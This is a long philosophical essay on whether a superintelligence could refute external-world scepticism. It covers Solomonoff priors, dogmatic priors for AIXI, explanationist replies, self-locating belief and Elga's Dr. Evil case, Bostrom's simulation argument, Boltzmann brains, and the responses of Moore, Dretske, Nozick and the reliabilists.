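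Solomonoff's thinker would consider the vat less likely than the ordinary world, because a program for the vat world presumably has to describe the vat and its computer as well as the world that the computer imitates. If this takes 50 more bits than a program for the ordinary world, the odds against the vat are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵ to 1. Fifty bits is only about as much information as six typed characters, so even a small difference in complexity gives enormous odds.

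This calculation does not refute scepticism, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. We could build another universal machine, also able to run any program, that treats every program as a description of what a vat's computer is imitating unless the program begins with a particular 50-bit code. On this machine, the ordinary world needs a program 50 bits longer than the vat does, so the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the vat. The two worlds produce the same observations, so no later data will bring the two machines' odds closer together.

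A 50-bit reversal is not especially large either. A program written in one computer language to run code written in another usually takes thousands of bits. Sterkenburg says that the ratio between the probabilities two such machines assign to any given sequence "can be literally anything".

Solomonoff's method gives short programs more weight, but Sterkenburg shows that its success at prediction is not a reason to trust short programs. The method is guaranteed to learn because it gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer can express. This guarantee holds on any universal machine, including the one that makes the vat the default, so the method's success doesn't support choosing the machine that favours the ordinary world.

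It is also unclear whether the method assigns any probability to our being in a vat. It predicts observations, and a vat program and an ordinary-world program that produce the same observations contribute to the same predictions. To get probabilities for what causes the observations, we must also assume that a program's weight is the probability of the world it describes. Even then, a program does not specify what its numbers stand for. The same program might equally well describe a wooden table, a file about a table in a vat's computer, or a demon's idea of a table.

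### Priors that experience never corrects

Leike and Hutter show how much harm a bad prior can do to an otherwise perfect agent. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has all the computing power it needs. AIXI uses a prior like Solomonoff's over all the environments a computer could simulate, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable rule for how to behave, however silly. They then imagine an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives it no further reward if it breaks the rule once. They call this outcome "hell". Finally, they choose a universal machine that gives the hell environment most of the prior weight, say about 99 per cent.

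As long as the agent obeys the rule, the hell environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent remains about 99 per cent confident that it is in the hell environment. It could find out the truth by disobeying once, but it expects disobeying to earn less than a hundredth of the highest possible reward. If obeying earns more than that, the agent keeps obeying and never learns that it is in the normal environment.

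In one example, the agent AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If it has a dogmatic prior in favour of a rule that gets only every third bit right, it will follow that rule and earn a third of the possible reward, which is less than it would earn by guessing.

These results are about how an agent behaves, and they do not show that a bad prior ruins prediction. Changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff's predictions. Hell also differs from a perfect vat, because the agent could test for it by breaking the rule. A mistake in the prior that no test could reveal can certainly last for ever, since even a testable one can.

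Leike and Hutter point out that we can't avoid the problem of peculiar machines by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine be easy to simulate on each other, because this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a dogmatic machine that gives hell a probability of 99 per cent needs only 7 extra bits to run the programs of the normal machine it was based on.

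In 2010 Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with easy simulations happening more often, and proposed that the machines that came up most in the long run would be the natural ones. He found that there is no stable long-run pattern.

Most people will still feel that a machine with a vat built into it is contrived, and they may be right. But that is a judgement about which starting points are reasonable, and it doesn't come from the data or the computer.

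### Does the ordinary world explain more?

The best argument that a better reasoner could answer the sceptic is that one of the two priors is more reasonable than the other. Jonathan Vogel has argued since 1990 that the ordinary world explains our experience better than any sceptical hypothesis does, and that this is a good reason to believe in it. Bertrand Russell stated the idea earlier, granting that life could be a dream but calling this "a less simple hypothesis" than common sense (quoted in James Beebe's *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, 2017).

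Vogel gives the sceptic two options. She can say only that a demon or a computer causes all my experiences, which is simple but does not explain why I see the same table every time I come back to the room. Or she can fill in the details, for example by saying that a file in the computer causes all the experiences I would otherwise get from a table. Her story then explains as much as the ordinary one, but Vogel argues that it needs extra rules to do so.

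For example, an orange rolls because it is round. The file for an orange is not round, so the computer needs a rule that makes the file act as if it were. Similarly, two solid objects cannot be in the same place at once, and Vogel thinks this is part of what it is to be a solid object in a place. The computer's files only list positions as numbers, and two files could list the same numbers, so the computer needs another rule to prevent this.

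Hasan (2018) develops this strategy in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*. He argues that a world of objects in space systematically explains the spatial part of visual experience, and explains it better than the traditional sceptical hypotheses do.

Vogel's second example is the weaker one. Physicists explain why two solid objects cannot occupy the same place by a law that applies to some particles, such as electrons, but not to others, such as photons. If they are right, the ordinary world needs this rule as well. A sceptic could also redesign the computer to store its world as a grid with room for only one thing in each square, so that two things could not share a place. Vogel might reply that the choice of a grid needs explaining. His general point survives these objections, because the detailed vat story repeats the whole structure of the ordinary story and adds a vat and a computer, which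 also have to exist somewhere and obey laws of their own.

Some philosophers argue that the evidence favours the ordinary world. A vat could give a brain any experiences, including meaningless noise, and only a small fraction of these would be orderly experiences of a stable world. If one vat in a million would produce orderly experience, then having such experience multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary world by about a million. The sceptic can reply that she meant only a vat that copies the ordinary world exactly. The likelihood ratio is then 1 again, but her hypothesis starts with a millionth of the prior probability of vats in general.

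The figure of one in a million rests on a guess about why anybody would run a vat. If most people who run vats want to copy a world like ours, as they might according to the simulation argument, the probability could be close to one. Pryor mentions the view that orderly experience would be unlikely in a dream or from a demon, but does not find it fully convincing.

Whichever version one prefers, the ordinary world and an exact copy make our experience equally likely, so better explanation can favour the ordinary world only through its prior probability. Hasan explicitly assumes that a better explanation of all the evidence is more probable than a worse one. The sceptic will ask why we should expect the world to be easy to explain.

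But rejecting the principle altogether would commit the sceptic to further doubts. All our evidence so far fits the hypothesis that the laws of nature will stop working tomorrow, and we reject that hypothesis because it adds a pointless complication. If the sceptic will not let us reject hypotheses for this reason, she must also accept Humean scepticism and doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. She may be willing to do so, but others who are tempted to doubt that they have hands may not want to go that far.

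Moretti also concludes that if simplicity and similar virtues can help to set the priors, dogmatism probably has no force of its own against the sceptic, because the priors would already be enough to answer the sceptic.

### Could a better reasoner see which priors are right?

What Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, a rational thinker's probabilities must be consistent with each other and must change in the right way when evidence comes in, but the thinker may start with any consistent probabilities. If this is right, a perfect reasoner could begin with odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of being a brain in a vat, and making it more intelligent would not reveal any mistake.

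Many people find this hard to believe. Somebody who has never seen the far side of the moon and is nearly certain that it is made of porcelain seems to be making a mistake, even if his probabilities are consistent. If such a prior is irrational, rationality must require more than consistency, and a better reasoner might understand those further requirements better than we do. People can learn mathematical truths by thinking, so perhaps they can learn some truths about reasonable priors the same way.

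Nobody has yet found a satisfactory rule, however. The obvious suggestion is to give every hypothesis the same probability, but the result then depends on how we count hypotheses, and the rule does not specify a correct way to count them. If there are two hypotheses, the ordinary world and a sceptical one, each gets a half. If we count the vat, the dream and the demon separately, the ordinary world gets only a quarter. We could raise its share again by dividing it into several versions.

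Solomonoff's rule of counting bits was a serious attempt to do better, but the count depends on the machine, so the rule needs a correct choice of machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two usual defences of the rule conflict. The first is that predictions based on different machines converge as the data come in, and the second is that real computers can approximate the method. But two approximations that a computer could run need not converge. A correct rule may still exist. People looked for a way to add up infinite series for a long time before they found one, and a superintelligence might find the right way to set priors. It would probably have to give an argument for the rule, though, since no experiment could confirm it.

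The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubts that philosophers could ever agree on such an argument. In *The Strife of Systems*, he traces their disagreements to different "cognitive values", judgements about what is important, central or prior in an inquiry. Gurba (2018) explains in *On Nicholas Rescher's Orientational Pluralism in Metaphilosophy* that philosophers hold different sets of these values and rank them differently. Rescher concludes that they will never reach a consensus, but not that philosophy is pointless or that one position is as good as another, because he thinks that people can have real conflicts of values and good reasons within them.

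His theory fits the dispute about the vat rather well. Vogel's argument will impress somebody who cares most about a simple and unified account of the world, but not somebody who cares most about believing nothing without a guarantee. Both understand the argument, and neither has made a mistake in logic. A superintelligence would need to rank these values too, and two that ranked them differently might disagree just as we do.

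However, scientists also differ in how much they value simplicity, and they still come to agree about many things because they keep getting new evidence. A theory with a lower prior can become more probable than its rival if it predicts that evidence better. Differences in values last longest where rival hypotheses predict the same evidence. So Rescher's theory may be right about scepticism but wrong about philosophical problems on which new evidence bears, as it did on Molyneux's question.

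Even then, people could be wrong about how to rank values. A person who demands a guarantee for every belief can realise that she has no guarantee for that demand either, and may give it up. A superintelligence might well produce better arguments of this kind.

We can use a simple test to find out whether an answer came from the evidence or from the prior. Suppose a superintelligence reports, after years of calculation, that the odds against the vat are a million to one. We can ask it to repeat the calculation from a prior a million times more favourable to the vat. If the original answer came from the evidence, the likelihood ratio would be large and the machine could tell us which observations made it so. If the new answer is even odds, and the machine's original prior was also a million to one against the vat, the years of calculation added nothing. The machine could still be right about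 the vat, but we would need to hear its argument for the prior.

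## Knowing everything except where one is

Suppose a thinker had a complete and correct description of the world, and that this settled the argument about priors. Like a lost traveller with a perfect map, she might still not know which of the people described was her.

### The two gods

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagines a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about what their world is like, including where each god lives and what he throws, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of the world equally well, so neither can tell where he is looking from.

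If one of the gods discovered that he was the one on the tallest mountain, he would learn something new. It could not be a new fact about what the world is like, because he already knew all of those.

Philosophers describe this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Ordinary ignorance means not knowing which possible world is the real one. If I don't know whether a certain glue dissolves in acetone, I don't know whether I live in a world where it does. The gods know which world is real, but not where they are in it. To represent this kind of ignorance, we need centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked in them, like a map with a "you are here" dot.

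Robert Stalnaker has replied that the gods may not know every fact. Two worlds could fit all the same general descriptions and differ only in that the gods have swapped mountains, and neither god knows which world is real. This changes how we classify their ignorance, but they still could not work out which world they were in from any general description, however long.

Ordinary people can have this problem too. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. After several laps, Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that someone was spilling sugar, but he dealt with his own bag only once he could think "I am making a mess". Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry argued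 that we cannot replace them with names or descriptions without losing the thought that leads to the action.

In another of Perry's examples, which Lewis discusses, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is.

Lewis explains that Lingens could work out who and where he is if his reading convinced him that only one person in the world is seeing exactly what he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor. A more intelligent Lingens would need fewer clues. He might identify the floor from the view out of a window, or the aisle from the subject of the nearest books. So intelligence can often solve a self-locating problem when the thinker's situation is unique, but it is much less useful when somebody else's situation seems exactly the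 same.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga describes such a case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has the same experiences as Dr. Evil at every moment, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate if he does not surrender within ten minutes.

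Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. This follows from what Elga calls the indifference principle. Two centred worlds should be given equal probability if they are the same possible world with different centres, and the individuals at those centres cannot tell their situations apart from the inside.

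He defends the principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him, and in the morning Al and his duplicate wake up with matching experiences. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but the result does not affect the duplication. Al knows all this in advance. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

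1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
2. If he learned that he was Al, the probability of heads would still be 10 per cent.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads would still be 10 per cent.

By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". By claim 3, so is "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable. Tails has a probability of 90 per cent, so each has 45 per cent. "Heads, and I am Al" has a ninth of that, which is 5 per cent. The probability that he is Al is 45 plus 5, or 50 per cent.

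To support the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up and put the other into a coma. Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what claim 3 describes. Elga says that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because he knew that someone would wake up feeling like this either way. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain that the coin had landed heads, although it had a 90 per cent chance of landing tails.

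Claim 3 comes close to assuming what Elga wants to prove, though. Someone might think that memories deserve some trust, and that Al should therefore wake up 90 per cent confident that he is Al. Al would then give a probability of 9 per cent both to "heads, and I am Al" (10 per cent of 90 per cent) and to "tails, and I am the duplicate" (90 per cent of 10 per cent). If he learned that one of these was true, he would give heads a probability of 50 per cent. He would get Elga's 10 per cent only if he already thought that he was equally likely to be either man. Elga's argument therefore depends on the intuition that waking up gives Al no evidence about the coin.

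### Risk and uncertainty

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that Dr. Evil should treat "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am the duplicate" alike, but denies that he must give each a probability of exactly one half. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 numbers the same probability, but nobody has a similar reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson represents this sort of uncertainty by a range of probabilities, and the same range, such as 20 to 80 per cent, could apply to both of Dr. Evil's possibilities.

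He thinks that Elga's coma case turns risk into uncertainty, and illustrates this with a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a race with six runners. Jane knows that this is how Mack bets, but she knows nothing about horses. She can give a precise probability, one sixth, to the die having landed on 2, but not to horse 2 winning. Then she hears Mack celebrating next door and learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she should be just as uncertain about the die as about the horse. In the same way, when Al wakes up in the coma case, he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no precise probability for being Al, he can no longer have one for heads.

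Weatherson also tests the principle on a woman called Morgan, whom Dr. Evil has duplicated infinitely many times. Each Morgan has a serial number on her left leg in invisible ink. The Morgans are immortal, and every fifty years Dr. Evil wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs, also in invisible ink. If Morgan learned that her left number was 57, only 58 possible right numbers, 0 to 57, would be no bigger, while infinitely many would be bigger. If she treated them all as equally likely, she would have to be certain that her right number was bigger. But if she had learned her right number first, she would have become certain that her left number was bigger. So whichever number she plans to learn first, she knows beforehand that she will end up certain that the other is bigger.

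This is a serious problem for the principle, although Weatherson does not call it a knockdown argument. A defender of Elga could say that infinite cases are strange on any view, and could limit the principle to finite numbers of duplicates.

Weatherson mentions that one could also resist Elga's conclusion by denying that two people with matching experiences must have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson, for example, thinks a person's evidence consists of what she knows. On this view, if Dr. Evil knew he was on the moon, his evidence would rule out his being the duplicate in the laboratory. This is close to Michael Williams's reply to the sceptic. Weatherson doesn't expect the argument to persuade Elga, who rejects such views of evidence.

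Greater intelligence would not help Dr. Evil decide which of the two he is, whoever is right about the probabilities. Any argument he found for being the original would also occur to his duplicate, and would lead the duplicate to a false conclusion. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could still protect himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats whose experiences match his, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. After reading the Force's message, he would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

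A superintelligence that ran as a computer program might have more reason for this kind of doubt than people do, because programs are easy to copy. AI systems also sometimes suspect that they are in a test, as a later section describes.

### The simulation argument

Nobody has duplicated us, as far as we know. But in 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that people with experiences like ours may be very common, and that most of them may be living in computer simulations. His argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation simulates its own history in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. (He assumes that this is possible. If a computer program can't be conscious, there are no simulated observers to count.)

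The number of simulated people depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have the technology to run ancestor simulations.
- *f* is the fraction of those civilisations that choose to run them.
- *N* is the average number of simulations that each of these civilisations runs.

For every real history there are on average *p* × *f* × *N* simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

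*pfN* ÷ (*pfN* + 1)

Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations reach the posthuman stage, 10 per cent of those run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then *pfN* is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the simulated fraction is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. A million may be a low estimate. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports that the 2003 paper suggested a civilisation using the resources of one planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, with less than a millionth of its processing power.

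The fraction can be small only if *p* or *f* is tiny. If just one posthuman civilisation in a billion ran simulations, for instance, *pfN* would be 0.00001, and only about 0.001 per cent of people would be simulated. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Only an extremely small fraction of posthuman civilisations are interested in running a significant number of ancestor simulations.
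3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

People often report the third claim as his conclusion, but he argues only that one of the three must be true. In the original paper he suggested dividing confidence roughly evenly among them.

Bostrom needs an indifference principle to get from "almost everyone like us is simulated" to "we are almost certainly simulated". His is somewhat bolder than Elga's, because it applies even if the simulated people don't have exactly our experiences. Bostrom thinks it is enough that we have no information suggesting that our experiences are more likely than other people's to be unsimulated.

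The formula also contained a mistake, which Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki pointed out eight years later. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that don't. Imagine a universe with two civilisations. One dies out after 99 million people have lived in it. The other reaches the posthuman stage after 1 million, and runs one simulation of its history. According to the formula, a third of all people are simulated, but the correct figure is 1 million out of 101 million, or about 1 per cent.

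Bostrom and Kulczycki repair the argument by assuming that the average populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. This is a weak assumption. If 100 billion people typically live in a civilisation before it can run simulations, the civilisations that never run them would need an average of more than 100 million billion people for the assumption to be false. With a steady population of 20 billion, it would take about 100 million years for that many people to live.

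Jonathan Birch pressed a more troubling objection in 2013. Our estimates of what computers can do come from the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, we may know very little about the computers outside it, so we would have less reason to believe that so many simulations exist. In *Simulation expectation*, Teruji Thomas reworks the argument in terms of what a person's total evidence supports, which he says avoids the problem. He also warns against assuming that we would be more likely to be in a simulation if we discovered that people were running lots of them. By Bayes' rule, the discovery would raise the odds only if simulated people were more likely than others to make it, and whoever runs our simulation might prevent us from running our own to save computing power.

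### Boltzmann brains

Physics gives us another reason to wonder where we are. Very rarely, the particles in a gas will bounce into an orderly arrangement by chance. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, particles will eventually form a working human brain, with memories of a life that never happened, which will fall apart a moment later. Cosmologists call this a Boltzmann brain, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. As *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) explains, Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo argued that some current models of the universe predict vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. If we apply Elga's principle to those with experiences just like ours, we should conclude that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains.

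Many physicists respond that we evidently aren't Boltzmann brains, so these models must be wrong. Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), thinks this response is too quick. He imagines a scientist who points out that he has arms and legs, sits in an office and can detect radiation left over from the big bang. But in a universe that fluctuates for long enough, observers with arms, offices and such radiation also form by chance, and they far outnumber those with a real past. Checking the radiation again doesn't help the scientist, because most observers who remember checking twice are chance fluctuations too.

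Carroll himself objects that these theories are "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If I am a random fluctuation, so is everything I think I know about physics, including my reasons for believing that the universe is full of fluctuations. So I cannot believe the theory and also believe I have good grounds for it. Carroll admits that the theory could still be true, and that no evidence could count noticeably against it, because such evidence might also be a fluctuation. He recommends giving these theories a prior probability of zero or nearly zero, if only on pragmatic grounds.

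Don Page disagrees with him. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), he argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. Most Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences, so experiences as orderly as ours would make up only a tiny share of those in a universe they dominate. Our experience is therefore strong evidence against theories that predict such a universe.

But Page's method requires us to compare ourselves with every observer in the universe, and Carroll describes a case from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki in which this seems wrong. Suppose biochemists thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a trillion intelligent creatures were floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they existed, a typical observer in the solar system would be one of them, so we could conclude just from being human that the chance is below 1 per cent. Carroll would compare us only with observers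 who have exactly our data. This avoids the mistake about Jupiter, but our orderly experience then no longer counts against the Boltzmann brains, which is why he needs the argument about cognitive instability.

Carroll's argument weakens the case for believing that we are Boltzmann brains. The case depended on physics, and if we accept its conclusion, we lose our reasons for trusting the physics. We could still be Boltzmann brains, but this possibility is only as threatening as Descartes' demon, which also had no evidence in its favour. Somebody who thinks that we must rule out the demon before we can know anything will say the same about Boltzmann brains. Dr. Evil cannot dismiss his doubt this way, because his reasons for believing that he has a duplicate would be just as good if he were the duplicate.

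*Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) treats cognitive stability as a test in cosmology, alongside a test of whether we are typical observers. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical proposal in *Realism about the external world*. Müller argues that physics describes the world from outside and cannot settle how likely we are to be one observer rather than another. Elga's principle would give an answer, but it doesn't come from physics.

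Müller proposes instead that you are a pattern of information and have no location. Both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains may contain this pattern. He compares asking which one you are to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or your right. He thinks you can still ask what you will experience next, and answers with a version of Solomonoff's rule, which treats futures as more likely if short programs can produce them. Under this rule, you should expect life to go on as usual, and not suddenly dissolve into radiation, however many Boltzmann brains exist.

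McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, objects that the rule gives the probability that "you" will move from one pattern to another without making clear what "you" are. If selves exist in addition to the patterns, the theory needs to explain what they are, and if they are only made up of patterns, it is unclear what makes one pattern rather than another your next one. Müller would reply that his theory needs no separate self, but a thinker who doesn't already share his starting point has little reason to replace physics with a rule for induction. The rule also relies on a preference for short programs, and the rule's success at prediction does not justify that preference, as explained in the previous section.

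Advances in knowledge have made these doubts easier to answer in some ways and harder in others. Descartes had to invent his demon, whereas the arguments about simulations and Boltzmann brains use estimates of computing power and models of the universe that nobody had in 1641. A superintelligence might find more such arguments that have not occurred to us, but it might also find out that some of these scenarios don't happen. Carroll and two colleagues, for example, have argued that empty space in the far future may settle into a state in which nothing really fluctuates, so that no Boltzmann brains would form. Whether they are right depends partly on disputed questions about quantum mechanics, which a better physicist might answer.

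### Is ordinary scepticism about where one is?

To test whether a sceptical hypothesis is self-locating, we can imagine someone who believes a complete description of the world and ask whether she would still doubt if the hypothesis was true. Suppose the hypothesis is that nothing exists except a single brain in a vat. The description would include either people, trees and cities or only the brain and its equipment, and either way she would know which situation she was in. So this hypothesis is about what the world is like rather than where she is in it.

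Elga deliberately does not apply his principle to hypotheses of this kind. If he did, you would have to think it just as likely that you are a lone brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person, which he calls absurd. He says it is reasonable to have very little confidence that you are a lone brain, even though your evidence does not rule it out. But he doesn't explain why, which is what the sceptic wants to know. The answer must come from the priors, as the previous section argued, or from a mistake in the sceptic's argument.

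He contrasts the lone brain with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains have experiences exactly like his, he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them. If there are many such brains, Elga's principle implies that he probably is.

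The maintenance man still has most of his beliefs about the world. He is sure that there are vats, brains and people who dust them, and doubts only whether he is one of the brains or one of the people. He has a reason to worry only because he knows so much about the world. Someone who doubted everything outside her own mind would have no grounds for believing that she had duplicates, so she couldn't use Elga's principle to support her doubt. A self-locating argument can therefore make a person doubt that she has hands, but it cannot establish external-world scepticism in full.

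New knowledge could still turn the vat hypothesis into a self-locating one. Suppose cosmologists established that the universe is large enough for every possible arrangement of matter to occur somewhere. Some brains in vats and some ordinary people would then have experiences that match yours, and the question would be how common each kind is. A superintelligence with better physics might be able to estimate that. But if there were infinitely many of both, it would face the same difficulty as Morgan, whose answer depended on which leg she looked at first.

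## Finding a mistake in the sceptical argument

A thinker could answer the sceptic without new evidence by showing that the sceptic's argument contains a mistake. In the Argument from Ignorance, premise 1 is that I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat, and premise 2 is that if I do not know this, I do not know that I have hands.

People developed most of the replies below in the last hundred years by thinking hard, without new observations, so these replies are a fair sample of what more thinking might achieve.

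### Moore's hands

Immanuel Kant called it a scandal to philosophy that nobody could prove the existence of things outside us. Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, claimed he could give many such proofs. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and added "and here is another". He concluded that two hands exist, and therefore that there are things outside our minds. He called this proof "perfectly rigorous" because its premises differ from its conclusion, he knew the premises were true, and the conclusion follows from them. He compared it to proving that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one.

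Moore's reasoning against the sceptic keeps premise 2 but rejects premise 1. I know that I have hands, so by the entailment principle I am in a position to know that I am not a handless brain. Premise 1 is therefore false. Logic cannot decide between Moore and the sceptic, because it only rules out accepting both premises while claiming to know that one has hands. Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than of any philosophical premise that counted against it.

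Moore's reasoning would be useless as a way of finding out whether one is in a vat. This is a better objection than the usual one, that he did not prove he had hands, since he admitted that and said that people can know things they cannot prove. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* explains the point with an animal at a zoo. Suppose you look at the animal to find out whether it is a mule disguised as a zebra. If it looks like a zebra, you conclude that it is a zebra, and so not a disguised mule. If it looks like something else, you also conclude that it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. You can tell before you look that you will reach this conclusion whatever the animal is.

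So a person who knows that she has hands may also know that she is not a handless brain, but if so, she must know it in some way other than by Moore's inference, and Moore does not say how. Landesman (1999), in *Moore's Proof of an External World and the Problem of Skepticism*, still argues that the proof refutes the sceptic. This is not absurd, because a proof can be sound even if it is no use to somebody who doubts its premises.

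Moore's proof is simple enough for a child to follow, and a superintelligence could hardly improve it. But the proof doesn't explain how Moore knew the premises. Explaining that requires a theory of perception, such as Pryor's dogmatism.

### Giving up the entailment principle

The zoo example comes from Fred Dretske, who used it in 1970 to argue that the entailment principle is false. You can see that the animal is a zebra, but you have not washed it or tested its DNA, and a well-disguised mule would look the same. Dretske concluded that you do not know it is not a disguised mule. "In this I agree with the skeptic", he wrote, in a passage that *Nozick and world tracking* quotes. He disagreed only with the sceptic's further inference that you do not know it is a zebra. In the vat argument, this means accepting premise 1 and rejecting premise 2.

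Nozick's (1981) theory of knowledge explains how this could be so. He proposed that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. You apply this condition by imagining the smallest change to the actual world that would make the belief false, and asking what you would then believe.

- Take "I have hands". If I had no hands, the likeliest reason is that I had lost them in an accident. I would have noticed, and would not believe that I had hands. The belief passes.
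- Take "I am not a brain in a vat". If I were one, everything would seem just as it does now, and I would still believe that I was not. The belief fails.

On Nozick's account, I can know that I have hands without knowing that I am not a handless brain in a vat, even though I can see that the first entails the second. The sceptic cannot object that the vat might perfectly copy the ordinary world, because Nozick already uses that possibility to explain why my belief that I am not a handless brain isn't knowledge.

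Nozick had to adjust the condition to deal with the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. She seems to know that he is well, but if he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. Nozick therefore required that the method of forming the belief stay the same. If her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill.

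Nozick's theory implies that I know that I have hands but don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat, which Keith DeRose called an "abominable conjunction". Alspector-Kelly thinks it sounds odd mainly because people say it about themselves. He imagines that he and his wife read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she buys coffee, he checks with the ticket agent that the timetable has not changed. It seems fair to say that she knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable is still correct, since only he checked.

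A more damaging objection shows how hard it is to give up the entailment principle and nothing else:

1. I know that I have hands.
2. "I have hands" is logically equivalent to "I have hands and I am not a handless brain", because anybody with hands satisfies both parts. So I can know the longer statement too.
3. Anyone who knows that two things are both true can know each of them. So I can know that I am not a handless brain.

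To avoid the conclusion, Nozick denied step 3, which is already a lot to deny. But he accepted that someone who knows a statement also knows its logical equivalents and the "either … or" statements that follow from it. "I have hands" entails "either I have hands or I am not a handless brain", which is equivalent to "I am not a handless brain" because nobody with hands is a handless brain. So even without step 3, someone who knows they have hands would also know they are not a handless brain. Alspector-Kelly concludes that Nozick's and Dretske's accounts are both inconsistent as written.

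Nozick's condition also seems too strict for some ordinary knowledge. If you left a glass of iced lemonade on a hot patio four hours ago, you know that the ice has melted. But if it had not melted, because somebody had put the glass in the fridge, you would still believe that it had. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops a version of the condition in which the reasons for a belief must depend on the facts, and claims that this version blocks scepticism while keeping the entailment principle.

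A fast and careful reasoner would be very good at this sort of work. The argument about handless brains takes three lines, and a machine could search for similar arguments, and for cases like the lemonade, to test any precisely stated theory of knowledge. It might find a theory that survived every test. If every theory had some drawback, though, somebody would still have to judge which drawback was worst.

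### Knowledge that depends on the facts

According to reliabilism, a belief can be knowledge if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can check this. Stine (1976) quotes David Armstrong's comparison with a thermometer, which is not defective just because it works only in a certain sort of environment. A kitchen thermometer that would melt in a furnace can still give the right temperature in a kitchen. Similarly, a woman's eyes can give her knowledge in the world she lives in, even though her brain would be wrong about everything if it were in a vat.

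Reliabilists therefore reject the sceptic's inference that because the brain lacks knowledge, the woman does too. Their experiences match, but only her beliefs come from working eyes.

Some philosophers add that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every situation close to the actual one where you still hold it. Nobody can yet keep a human brain in a vat and give it a convincing life, so I am not such a brain in any close situation. My belief that I am not one is therefore safe. If it also meets the other conditions for knowledge, premise 1 is false, and we can keep the entailment principle.

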